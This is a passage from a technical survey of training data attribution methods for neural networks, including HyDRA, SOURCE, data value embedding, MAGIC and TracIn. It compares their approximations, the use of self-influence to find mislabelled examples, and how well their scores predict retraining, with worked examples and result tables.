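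The estimates are less accurate for networks partly because the formula doesn't account for changes in the Hessian as the parameters move. For non-convex losses, Hara and colleagues prove an error bound that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

Storage is the main obstacle. A model with 100 million parameters takes 0.4 GB at 4 bytes per parameter, so saving it at each of 10,000 steps would take 4 TB. Hara and colleagues therefore also tried retracing only the last of 20 passes through the data. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing the images that either version identified as harmful significantly lowered the test error, and the shorter version did about as well as the full one.

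On its own, this result supports the shortcut less than it seems to. Hara and colleagues retrained the networks with the selected images left out only in the last pass, so the result doesn't measure the harm the images did in the first 19 passes, which is what the shortcut leaves out. In an appendix, they separately report retraining without the images in every pass.

### HyDRA: leaving out the Hessian

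*HYDRA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) follows the training run forwards instead. For each training example, it estimates how the example's weight in the objective has affected the parameters, and updates that estimate at every step. Explaining a new prediction then takes only one dot product per training example. But each step needs a Hessian calculation for every training example. Tracking 20,000 images through a single pass took about 49 hours for a small image classifier.

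The fast version sets the Hessian of the training loss to zero, which cuts the time to about 3 minutes and leaves weight decay as the only source of shrinkage. Without weight decay, the product disappears and the score becomes first-order TracIn with the test gradient taken at the end of training. In the two-step run, A would get +0.846, so the shortcut again leaves out the effects through later steps that the method was meant to include.

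The method also uses a lot of memory, because it stores a vector for every training example, with one entry per model parameter. For the 176,122-parameter classifier and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, these vectors would take about 35 GB.

Chen and colleagues argue that leaving out the Hessian does little harm. In a test with 500 images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, the fast version's ranking had a correlation of 0.986 with that of the full version, compared with 0.820 for influence functions. The fast version gave the wrong sign for 1.4 percent of images, and influence functions did so for 13 percent. However, the test treated the full version as correct and didn't retrain any models to check it.

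Their theory offers limited reassurance. The bound on the error is inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay, so it is loose when the decay is weak. They also state that the error vanishes if the learning rate falls exponentially, but this can't be true in general, because exponentially falling learning rates have a finite sum and the later steps are too small in total to erase an early error completely.

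### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Hessian but avoids storing every step. Its method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and assumes that gradients and curvature stay steady within each. It also averages over the random choice of batches, so it doesn't require a record of exactly when training used an example.

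Suppose a segment has K steps with average learning rate $\bar\eta$, average Hessian $\bar H$ and average gradient $\bar g$ on the example. With n training examples, leaving the example out of this segment changes the parameters at the segment's end by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(I - e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}\right)\bar H^{-1}\,\bar g$$

Each later segment multiplies this change by its own $e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}$, which replaces the long product of individual steps.

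SOURCE behaves like TracIn in some directions and like influence functions in others. In a direction with curvature h, it multiplies the gradient by $(1-e^{-\bar\eta Kh})/h$. When the curvature is low or the segment is short, this factor is close to the training time $\bar\eta K$, so the gradients add up as they do in TracIn. When the curvature is high or the segment is long, it is close to 1/h, the inverse Hessian of influence functions. In the one-parameter model, where h is 2.5, the factor is 0.088 after a training time of 0.1, close to the TracIn value of 0.1, and 0.397 after a training time of 2, close to the influence-function value of 0.4.

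In the experiments, Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints grouped into three segments, and approximated the Hessian one layer at a time using EK-FAC. This takes about six times as much compute as influence functions with the same approximation. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment and takes three times as much compute as those influence functions.

The LDS on Fashion-MNIST comes from retraining on random halves of the training set. The second column of results shows scores averaged over ten training runs, except for TRAK, which combines runs in its own way.

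| Method | LDS, one run | LDS, ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HyDRA, fast version | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, faster version | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

HyDRA's low score casts doubt on the claim that the Hessian hardly matters. Averaging over ten runs barely improves TracIn or HyDRA, so noise from a single run isn't their main problem here.

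The ranking of these methods depends on how long training lasts. When Bae and colleagues trained for only three passes on data with corrupted labels or target values, TracIn did better than influence functions, and SOURCE did better than both. This fits the influence-function formula, whose inverse Hessian describes a model that has had time to converge. SOURCE assumes steady gradients and curvature, an assumption that Bae and colleagues warn may fail when large transformers are pretrained.

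### Data value embedding: one vector per use of an example

Language models often see each text only once during pretraining, so it makes sense to ask how a text affected the model at the step where it appeared. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) estimate the effect of removing an example from one step of a specific run. They separate the formula into the final test gradient and everything else, which they call the *data value embedding*. The embedding doesn't depend on the test example, so one can compute it once and reuse it for any test example.

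To avoid computing Hessians, they replace each one with a sum of outer products of the batch's own gradients. The embedding v(z) of an example used at step t then follows from the embeddings of later examples:

$$v(z) = \eta_t\Big[\nabla L(z,\theta_t) - \sum_{k>t}\,\sum_{x\in B_k}\big(\nabla L(x,\theta_k)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\big)\,v(x)\Big]$$

The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. Each later example x subtracts part of z's effect, in proportion to how similar the gradients of x and z are. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text about quantum computing, which keeps its influence on the final model if few similar texts follow but loses some of it if many do, because the model learns much the same thing from them.

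The squared gradient can be a poor replacement for the Hessian. In the two-step run, B's squared gradient is 0.16 but its Hessian is 4, so A would get a score of +0.832 instead of 0.508. Wang and colleagues intend the replacement for the cross-entropy loss, where it works better but still understates the curvature on examples that the model fits well. With two classes and a probability of 0.99 on the correct one, the squared gradient with respect to the logit is 0.0001, while the true curvature is 0.0099. The two match on average if the model's probabilities reflect how often each label occurs. That condition is more plausible for a language model on its first pass through the data than for a small network that has memorised its training set.

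Wang and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1 percent of the Pile, a text collection. They compressed each gradient to 1,024 numbers by random projection. The stored vectors took up 171 GB, about the same as for a fast version of influence functions, but the method processed 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for the influence functions. Much of this advantage comes from saving the gradients during training, so the engineer has to plan for it before training starts.

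The embeddings suggest that an example's influence on the final Pythia model depends strongly on when it appears in training, even after dividing by the learning rate. Influence was very high briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end. Later training erased less of the early examples' effect because their gradients were large and the gradients that followed shrank quickly. Examples from the middle were followed by many steps with gradients of similar size, which erased more of their effect.

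A separate experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this pattern. They trained Pythia-410M with batches chosen to match a validation set. Choosing batches only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as choosing them throughout. Choosing them only at the start, for less than 4 percent of training, gave about half the improvement.

Wang and colleagues compared the scores with the effects of actually removing training examples only for a small MNIST network trained with plain gradient descent, where the rank correlation was high. For language models, they used the same formula to approximate Adam, although it omits Adam's division by the square root of the average squared gradient.

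### MAGIC: the exact derivative

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the final test loss with respect to each training example's weight, without approximating the Hessian. The weight multiplies the example's loss and is normally 1. With the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, the final test loss is a deterministic function of these weights. The derivative accounts for everything the optimiser carries from step to step, including Adam's running averages.

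The calculation uses REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that goes backwards through training without storing every step. As *GUILD* (2026) explains, REPLAY recovers the model at an unsaved step by repeating the updates from the last checkpoint before that step. *GUILD* applies MAGIC to imitation learning to estimate how changing the weight of each recorded demonstration would affect performance.

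MAGIC computes the exact derivative, which describes the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight rather than the effect of removing the example. In the two-step run, MAGIC would give A a score of 0.508, while the effect of removing A is 0.524.

This matters little when one removes a small part of a large dataset. With a random 1 percent of the training data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B, which Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned on instructions. The best competing method scored about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and the competitors did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC also predicted the size of the loss, not just the ranking. Its scores fell as the share of removed data rose towards 20 percent.

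The comparison is somewhat uneven. Ilyas and Engstrom retrained with the same starting parameters and data order as the original run, the setting that MAGIC models. The competing methods, TRAK and influence functions with EK-FAC, aren't designed to predict variation specific to one run, so their low scores reflect both that variation and poor estimates.

A bigger limitation is that each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so explaining 1,000 predictions would take the computation of 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. For a single CIFAR-10 image, MAGIC was still 20 to 100 times faster than its competitors, but their running time hardly grows with the number of test examples. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to solve this problem by recovering the derivatives for many test examples together.

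MAGIC also needs training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, and many standard training procedures don't. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could fix this simply by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The scores then leave out the data used in those steps, which matters if the start of training is as important as it was for Pythia.

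The table compares how the five methods handle later steps and what they require.

| Method | Treatment of later steps | What it stores | Cost of another test example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hara and colleagues | Hessian of every batch | parameters at every step | one backward pass through the run |
| HyDRA, fast version | weight decay only | one full-length vector per training example | one dot product per training example |
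| SOURCE | average Hessian per segment | a few checkpoints | training gradients at each checkpoint |
| Data value embedding | outer products of gradients | one compressed vector per example and step | one dot product per vector |
| MAGIC | exact derivative | some checkpoints | three to five training runs |

### Training in stages

TracIn's omission matters most for examples whose early effect is undone by later training. Suppose the one-parameter model trains only on A until θ = 1, where the test loss is 0, and then only on B for a training time of 1. θ falls to 0.018 and the test loss rises to 4.34. Ideal TracIn gives A a score of +4.50 and B a score of −4.34. But without A, θ would have stayed at 0 and the test loss would have been 4.50, so removing A raises the final loss by only 0.16.

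Influence functions also fail here, because they assume the model has converged on both examples together, at θ = 0.2. SOURCE can treat each stage as a segment. The second stage multiplies A's parameter change by $e^{-4}$, or 0.018, which gives the correct final θ.

Language models are also pretrained and then fine-tuned on different data. Fine-tuning erases earlier parameter changes along directions where the fine-tuning loss is sharply curved and mostly preserves them along directions where it is flat. Reducing the scores of all the pretraining examples by the same factor therefore can't correct TracIn.

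Bae and colleagues tested this situation by training networks on images of digits rotated by several angles, then on digits rotated by another angle. They asked how the first stage affected the final predictions. They ran a similar test on pictures in different styles. SOURCE performed strongly in both tests, and its scores from a single run usually beat the other methods' averages over ten runs.

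### One order or an average over many

Engineers usually shuffle the data within a stage, so an example's position is random. In the two-step run, B has no effect if it comes first, and the table shows how this changes the results.

| Order | A, ideal TracIn | A, removal effect | B, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | +0.855 | +0.524 | −0.331 |
| B, then A | +0.855 | +0.855 | 0 |
| Average | +0.855 | +0.689 | −0.166 |

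The average doesn't describe either run. It is useful to someone deciding whether to include A when training a new model, because the next shuffle could produce either order. But someone investigating why an existing model made a mistake needs the row for the order used in its training.

Bae and colleagues prefer to average over runs because the effect of removing an example from a single run can be noisy and specific to that run. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that people often want to know about one specific model, which an average over runs doesn't describe. They also point out that one can average MAGIC's results over different starting parameters and data orders, but can't recover the effect in one run from an average alone.

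However, ideal TracIn can also give different scores to examples that have the same effect. It gave +0.855 to one copy of A and +0.693 to an identical copy used in the next step. Removing either copy has the same effect, because both reduced runs end at θ = 0.1, where the test loss is 0.693 higher than after training on both copies. The first copy makes a larger change, but the second copy's step shrinks that change by a factor of 0.9, so the two copies contribute equally.

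Averaging over random orders is harder to justify when engineers choose the order deliberately. If they put easy texts before hard ones, the average describes training runs they would never carry out. SOURCE averages over positions within a segment but keeps the segments in order. This suits training with fixed stages and shuffled data inside each stage, but it can't show the effect of an example's exact position within a segment.

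## Finding mislabelled examples by self-influence

Computing a training example's influence score on itself requires no test example, so an engineer can rank a whole dataset by self-influence and have someone check the labels of the highest-ranked examples. Researchers also test attribution methods this way, using labels they have deliberately corrupted.

### Why a wrong label scores high

When the training example is also the test example, the TracInCP score becomes

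$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_{t_i})\rVert^2$$

A squared length is never negative, so every training example is a proponent of itself, and only the size of the score varies.

Suppose the one-parameter model trains on ten examples with f = 1. The correct label is 1 for all of them, but one is mislabelled 0. Without a penalty, θ settles at 0.9. The gradient there is −0.1 on each correctly labelled example and 0.9 on the mislabelled one, so the mislabelled example's score is 81 times as high. Retraining gives the same ratio. Removing the mislabelled example raises the loss on it by 0.095, while removing a correctly labelled one raises its loss by only 0.0012, because eight of the remaining examples have the same label.

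This model can't fit the wrong label, but a large network often can. Suppose a two-class network assigns a mislabelled example's given label a probability of 0.1 early in training and 0.998 at the end. For a correctly labelled example, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.999. The squared norms of the gradients with respect to the logits are then 1.62 for the mislabelled example and 0.02 for the correct one early on, but 0.000008 and 0.000002 at the end. The final ratio is only 4, and in the last layer a correctly labelled example with features twice as long would score as high as the mislabelled one. A sum that includes the early checkpoint separates the two clearly.

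Removing a mislabelled example from the training set probably has a large effect on the model's prediction for that example, because a network trained without it would likely predict the true class. A tiny self-influence score computed from the final model is then a poor estimate of that effect.

For representer points, the ranking uses |α| for the example's own label. If the last layer was trained on the labels with cross-entropy, |α| is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that label, and the loss is −ln p. Both fall as p rises, so ranking by |α| gives the same order as ranking by the loss.

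### The two founding experiments

Yeh and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish automobiles from horses in CIFAR-10 after flipping 40 percent of the labels. Its test accuracy was only 55 percent. A simulated user then checked some of the training images, corrected any wrong labels and retrained the model. The user checked images in order of |α| or influence-function value, or at random.

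Over five random splits, representer points found about as many flipped labels as influence functions, and both found more than random checking. Correcting the labels found by representer points gave higher test accuracy than correcting those found by influence functions, so the two methods must have found partly different errors. But |α| ranks examples in the same order as the loss, so these results don't show that representer points are better than the loss for this task.

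Pruthi and colleagues used a ResNet-56 and all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They first trained a model on the correct labels, then changed 10 percent of the labels to the wrong class that this model rated most likely, which made the errors more plausible than random ones. Training on the altered labels lowered test accuracy from 93.4 to 87.0 percent.

Of the 50,000 training images, about 5,000 had wrong labels. TracIn found more than 80 percent of these in the first 20 percent of its ranking, while influence functions and representer points each found less than 50 percent. Checking 20 percent of the images at random would find about 20 percent of the wrong labels. Correcting the labels that TracIn found also improved test accuracy the most.

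All three methods used only the last layer, so TracIn's better result didn't come from using more of the network. However, TracIn used nine checkpoints, from epoch 30 to epoch 270, while the others used only the end of training. By then the network fitted 99.6 percent of its training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of TracIn's advantage came from its formula and how much from the earlier checkpoints.

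TracIn also did best on MNIST, where the network had probably not fitted all the wrong labels, since it reached only 89.9 percent accuracy on the altered training set. So TracIn's advantage may not come only from measuring influence before the network fits the wrong labels.

### Comparison with the loss

*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) makes it easier to separate these explanations. It describes most detection methods as a measurement on a trained model, often repeated over several models or checkpoints and then combined. TracIn measures the squared gradient length and sums it over checkpoints. One can keep the checkpoints and replace this measurement with one that takes less compute, such as the loss.

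*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends self-influence, a gradient-based score, over simpler signals such as the loss, despite the extra work, because it has a firmer theoretical basis. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared self-influence with simpler signals directly in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. They fine-tuned two kinds of image classifier for 40 epochs, until the classifiers had fitted almost all the wrong labels. Many of these labels were real mistakes by human annotators.

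The table shows results for one of the classifiers, a small vision transformer. Each number is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Labels | Wrong | Self-influence, final model | Loss, final model | TracIn, five checkpoints | Loss after epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, several annotators combined | 9% | 0.881 | 0.880 | 0.987 | 0.990 |
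| CIFAR-10, worst human labels | 40% | 0.747 | 0.757 | 0.934 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 60% | 0.734 | 0.757 | 0.842 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 40% | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.920 | 0.932 |

Self-influence computed on the final model is no better than the loss at finding mislabelled examples. Adding earlier checkpoints helps a great deal, but the loss at a single early checkpoint does even better. In Li and colleagues' eight comparisons, the early loss beat TracIn in seven and was 0.001 behind in the other. Most of TracIn's advantage over final-model scores therefore seems to come from using earlier checkpoints, and an engineer who has one can get the same benefit from its loss without computing gradients for individual examples.

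TracIn did much worse when the wrong labels named similar classes. With 40 percent of CIFAR-100 labels moved to a related class, its AUC fell to 0.709, while the final loss scored 0.590. Li and colleagues' method reached 0.935 using only the final model. It measures how the gradient is spread over the parameters, rather than the gradient's length. It flags an example if changing the label to the nearest other class makes this pattern more typical of its class. The gradient therefore still contains evidence of a wrong label that the model has fitted, but self-influence can't detect it because it keeps only the length.

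For text, the same researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, DeBERTa (a similar model) and the language model Qwen3-1.7B. On news articles where 38 percent of the human labels were wrong, TracIn had an AUC between 0.838 and 0.845 for all three models. Self-influence in the final model had an AUC of 0.538 for RoBERTa, 0.474 for DeBERTa and 0.653 for Qwen3-1.7B. Over nine combinations of model and dataset, TracIn averaged 0.760, compared with 0.556 for final self-influence and 0.564 for the final loss. Li and colleagues don't report AUCs for the early loss on text, so it is unclear whether it would beat TracIn there too.

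Other recent comparisons on artificial errors found smaller differences between attribution methods than the 2020 experiment did. *f-INE* (2025) introduces a method that accounts for random variation between training runs. On MNIST with random wrong labels on 20 percent of the examples, the method did about as well as TracIn and about 4 percent better than influence functions. *Integrated Influence* reports similar AUCs for all the methods it tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

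### How stable the rankings are

If self-influence measures a property of the data, a second training run should give a similar ranking of the examples. Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) tested this in *Make Every Example Count* on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They fine-tuned LongT5, a language model for long inputs, and computed self-influence with a fast form of influence functions. The table compares rankings from pairs of training runs. The top tenths of two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10 percent.

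| What changed between the runs | Layers used | Overlap of the top tenths | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, data order and starting parameters | first | 78% | 0.78 |
| | last | 88% | 0.93 |
| Model size, from 220 to 770 million parameters | first | 68% | 0.63 |
| | last | 42% | 0.43 |
| Type of attention | first | 61% | 0.59 |
| | last | 42% | 0.29 |

When only the training settings changed, TracIn's rankings were at least as stable, with rank correlations of 0.94 for the first layers and 0.95 for the last. On a very noisy collection of translations from the web, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.90, but the top tenths of the rankings overlapped by only about 64 percent.

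Rankings are therefore fairly repeatable for a given architecture but don't transfer reliably to another. The last layers are the most stable under one kind of change and the least stable under the other. An engineer who uses a small model's scores to clean data for a larger model can't assume that the same examples would rank highest with both.

A stable self-influence ranking can still be poor at identifying wrong labels. When Bejan and colleagues shuffled 10 percent of the labels in Natural Questions, 94 percent of the altered examples ranked in the top 30 percent, but only 29 percent ranked in the top 20 percent. They suggest that other unusual examples ranked highest.

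The results were different for natural errors. Among 205 examples that experts had checked, none of the mislabelled ones ranked in the top 20 percent, and most were in the middle or lower part of the ranking. The sample of errors is small, since only about 16 percent of the dataset's annotations are wrong, but the result suggests that a method can find planted errors while missing the mistakes that annotators make.

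### Wrong, rare or just hard

An example can have a high self-influence score because it is mislabelled, correctly labelled but rare, or ambiguous or difficult. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a high score as a sign that the example is surprising or difficult for the model to fit, which applies to all of these cases.

George and colleagues explain why the data alone may not show whether a label is wrong. They count an example as mislabelled if its label is very unlikely given its input. If a photograph has hundreds of close neighbours labelled "horse", the label "automobile" is almost certainly a mistake. If it has only three close neighbours, an unexpected label could be a mistake, or the photograph could be the only example of an unusual case. If the neighbours are split evenly between two classes, neither label counts as wrong.

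*A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) tests whether self-influence can find correctly labelled examples that contradict a misleading pattern in the data. If most photographs of cows show grass, a photograph of a cow on a beach is such an example. It may score high for the same reason as a mislabelled photograph, but deleting it would make the model rely even more on the grass.

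In real data, wrong labels tend to occur on hard inputs. Li and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-10 in which about 50 people had labelled each image, and trained on one randomly chosen person's label for each. About 62 percent of the wrong labels were on images where fewer than 90 percent of people chose the true class, compared with 10 percent of the right labels. Tests that alter labels at random put errors on easy and hard images alike, so wrong labels are easier to tell apart from hard examples in these tests than they often are in practice.

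This matters when engineers delete the highest-ranked examples without checking them. On TriviaQA, a carefully made set of quiz questions, Bejan and colleagues removed the top 10 percent, and the share of exactly correct answers fell from 78.1 to 74.6 percent. They don't report removing a random 10 percent, so part of the fall may come from having less data. But on the noisy web translations, keeping only the lowest-scoring 10 percent raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 21.4 to 30.5.

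Bejan and colleagues also tried an alternative to a fixed cutoff. They grouped the data by self-influence and used an algorithm to select, during training, which group to draw from next. This scored 31.4 points on the translations, slightly better than deletion, and on Natural Questions it beat both deletion and training on all the data.

### Why this test says little about other scores

The main purpose of TracIn and representer points is to relate a training example to a different example, and self-influence doesn't test this. Suppose two examples have the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3). Each has a self-influence of 25, and the score between them is 24. If a faulty method reversed the second gradient to (−4, −3), both self-influence scores would still be 25, but the score between the examples would be −24. Even if the method gave every gradient a random direction and kept its length the same,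 it would find exactly as many wrong labels, but its scores between different examples would be meaningless.

*The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) notes that, for self-influence, TracIn and influence functions in effect compute the size of each example's gradient. With influence functions, the inverse Hessian also affects that size. For representer points, the test uses |α| and ignores feature similarity, so a formula with the wrong sign would do equally well, even though it would swap excitatory and inhibitory examples.

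Bejan and colleagues contrast their stability results for self-influence with K and Søgaard's earlier study of influence between different examples, where the rank correlation between runs was below 0.07 and the top tenths overlapped by at most 33 percent. The studies used different models and data, but the gap is so large that evidence about self-influence can't be assumed to hold for other scores.

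The test also scores methods on how well they find wrong labels, which isn't the same as how well they measure influence. A method that perfectly measured each example's effect on itself would rank many rare, correctly labelled examples near the top, and these would count as errors. Ranking examples by their loss after two epochs does extremely well on the test, even though it doesn't measure any example's influence on another.

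Some label-noise tests use scores between different examples. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) scores each training example by its influence on a separate set with clean labels, on the assumption that wrong labels make the model perform worse on that set. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) instead looks for training examples that raise the loss on misclassified test examples.

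These tests depend on the direction of the gradients, so a method that reversed that direction would fail them. But they average or add up scores over many test examples, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. A method could therefore identify training examples that are harmful overall and still explain a particular prediction incorrectly.

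## How well the scores predict retraining

A test of self-influence doesn't check the scores between different examples. The direct way to check those is to retrain the model on changed data and compare its outputs with the outputs predicted from the scores.

### Why removing one example is a noisy test

Variation between training runs easily hides the effect of a single example. Suppose removing an example changes a test loss by 0.001, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. Measuring the effect with a standard error of half its size would take 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

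Removing many examples at once increases the effect but not the noise. Suppose 10,000 training examples each have an effect of about 0.001, some positive and some negative, and the effects add up. Across random halves of the training set, the loss varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, five times the noise. Even with one training run per half, perfect scores would correlate at 0.98 with the measured losses.

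If retraining noise is as large as the effect of changing the subset, the best possible correlation is about 0.71. Averaging four runs per subset raises this limit to 0.89. A low LDS can therefore result from noisy retraining as well as poor scores, and published tables rarely show what a perfect method would have scored.

Another way to remove the noise is to repeat the original run exactly, with the same starting parameters and data order but without one example. Liu and colleagues did this for 50 training sequences and measured the loss on 64 others. The changes were so small that the researchers had to turn off dropout (which randomly disables units during training) and a reduced-precision number format. On GPT-2, MAGIC's scores had a rank correlation of 0.833 with the measured changes, close to the 0.845 of the best method they tested. The effect of removing a single example can therefore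 be measured, but the result describes one particular run.

### A small LDS calculation

We add two training examples to A and B in the one-parameter model. C has f = 1 and y = 2, and D has f = 2 and y = 1. Training on all four without a penalty ends at θ = 0.5. At that point, with a learning rate of 1, the TracIn scores for the output on the test example (f = 3) are +1.5 for A, −6 for B, +4.5 for C and 0 for D.

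For each of the six subsets of two examples, the table compares the sum of the scores with the prediction of a model trained only on that subset.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Prediction after retraining | Rank by sum | Rank by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, D | −6.0 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
| A, B | −4.5 | 0.60 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C | −1.5 | 1.20 | 3 | 3 |
| A, D | +1.5 | 1.80 | 4 | 4 |
| C, D | +4.5 | 2.40 | 5 | 5 |
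| A, C | +6.0 | 4.50 | 6 | 6 |

Two ranks differ by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 2. With six subsets, the rank correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{6\,(6^2 - 1)} = 0.94$$

The mistake comes from D. The full model fits D exactly, so D's score is zero, and removing D from the full training set changes nothing. But when B is the only other example, adding D raises the prediction from 0 to 0.75, while adding A raises it only to 0.60. D's score describes its effect when the other three examples are also in the training set, but each subset that includes D contains only one of them.

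Influence functions give the same ranking here because the Hessian is a single number. Representer values also give this ranking if the penalty is weak. Differences between the methods appear only in models with more parameters.

### Results on instruction-tuned models

In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They drew 100 random subsets from each of four instruction datasets, fine-tuned a model on each subset, and measured its loss on the test examples.

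The table compares gradient methods with methods that use only text or hidden states. LoGra is an influence-function method that compresses each gradient and scales it to length 1. TF-IDF counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. GTE-Small is a general-purpose model that turns a text into a vector, and RDS compares the language model's own last-layer features. The last row is AirRep, the paper's new method.

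| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.148 | 0.092 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| LESS | 0.164 | 0.096 | 0.130 | 0.256 | 0.162 |
| LoGra, 1,152 numbers per example | 0.133 | 0.069 | 0.102 | 0.248 | 0.138 |
| LoGra, 18,432 numbers per example | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.268 | 0.185 |
| TF-IDF | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.249 | 0.100 |
| RDS | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.119 | 0.039 |
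| GTE-Small | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.268 | 0.077 |
| AirRep | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.461 | 0.262 |

On average, TracIn scores only slightly higher than word matching with TF-IDF, but the results differ greatly between datasets. On FLAN, which contains 66 language tasks, TracIn scores 0.148 and TF-IDF 0.025. On SafeRLHF, where each response is labeled safe or unsafe, TF-IDF scores more than twice as high as TracIn.

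A likely reason is that the share of unsafe responses in a subset determines much of its effect, and unsafe responses are easy to recognise from their words. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues checked how often the top-ranked training example had the same safety label as the test example. The labels matched 91 percent of the time for GTE-Small and 83 percent for the larger version of LoGra.

LESS also does far better than TracIn on SafeRLHF, although the two are nearly level on Alpaca. LESS compares directions instead of using raw dot products, but it also adjusts for the optimiser and uses different parameters, so the table can't show which of these differences helped.

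AirRep instead learns to predict the results of retraining. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded the resulting losses. They then trained a small text-embedding model so that its scores ranked the subsets by loss. Because the losses were noisy, they ignored pairs of subsets with nearly equal losses. When AirRep scores a group of training examples, it gives more weight to those most relevant to the test example instead of adding up their scores.

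AirRep's lead is less surprising because its training objective closely matches the test. The test data were new to it, but it had learned from retrained models and the gradient methods had not. Without the weighting of examples within a group, AirRep's average falls to 0.198, close to the larger LoGra's 0.185. Adding a similar weighting to LoGra hardly helped, so the weighting has to be learned together with the embeddings.

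AirRep also doesn't use the model whose prediction needs explaining. A single version, trained on results from the 0.5-billion-parameter model, did about as well as the best gradient methods on models with up to 7 billion parameters. That makes it attractive for choosing data, but it can't be used to explain why two models trained on the same data gave different answers.

### Further training as a standard

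Retraining from scratch is impossible for someone who has downloaded a finished model without its training code. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose a different standard for this case. One continues training the finished model on the full dataset, does the same again without one example, and compares the two results. If $\theta_{\text{all}}$ and $\theta_{-i}$ are the parameters after further training with and without example i, the example's effect on the test loss is

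$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[L(z', \theta_{-i}(\xi)) - L(z', \theta_{\text{all}}(\xi))\big]$$

where ξ is the random order of the data and the average is over many orders. Subtracting the result for the full dataset matters because most finished models have not converged, so they would keep changing even if no example were missing.

This means the scores measure how sensitive the finished model is to an example instead of how much the example contributed to it. An example could have shaped the model early in training but have almost no effect on it now.

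The one-parameter model shows how the approximations behave. Training on A and B has converged to θ = 0.2, so further training on both leaves θ unchanged. Further training without A moves θ towards 0. The table gives the change in θ, with the loss summed over the examples.

| Further training time | Actual change | First-order estimate | Influence-function estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0078 | −0.0080 | −0.16 |
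| 0.1 | −0.066 | −0.080 | −0.16 |
| 1 | −0.196 | −0.800 | −0.16 |

The first-order estimate, which corresponds to TracIn at the final checkpoint, assumes that removing A's gradient has the same effect at every step. It is very accurate at first and then overshoots. The influence-function estimate approximates the end result of training without A, so it is useless at the start and reasonable later. It is never exact because A makes up half the training set.

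Wei and colleagues tested eight gradient methods on small networks for four tabular datasets, an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. They left out 50 or 100 training examples, one at a time, and averaged the effects over 100 data orders. They compared each method's scores with the measured effects using the cosine between the two lists, which ignores differences in overall scale.

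The results had the same general pattern as the small example. Plain gradient dot products were among the most accurate methods early in training but got worse as it continued. Most influence-function methods held steady or improved, but they never matched the dot products' best early results within the amount of training tested.

All the methods did much worse for CIFAR-10 and BERT. Wei and colleagues concede that one could call the scores "actually similar" to the results of further training only for first-order methods and short training, and perhaps not at all for these two models. Averaging over more data orders improved the agreement, mostly within the first 10 or 20 orders.

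Dot products generally did better than cosines here, unlike in the tests of data selection and noisy images. The further-training test measures how much the loss changes, which depends partly on the length of the training gradient, and cosines leave that length out.

Wei and colleagues conclude that gradient methods suit this setting better than retraining from scratch. That is reasonable for the formulas, but the standard has no natural point at which to stop training, and the ranking of the methods depends on how long one trains. Wei and colleagues leave open how much training is right.

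### Stating a fact and changing the answer

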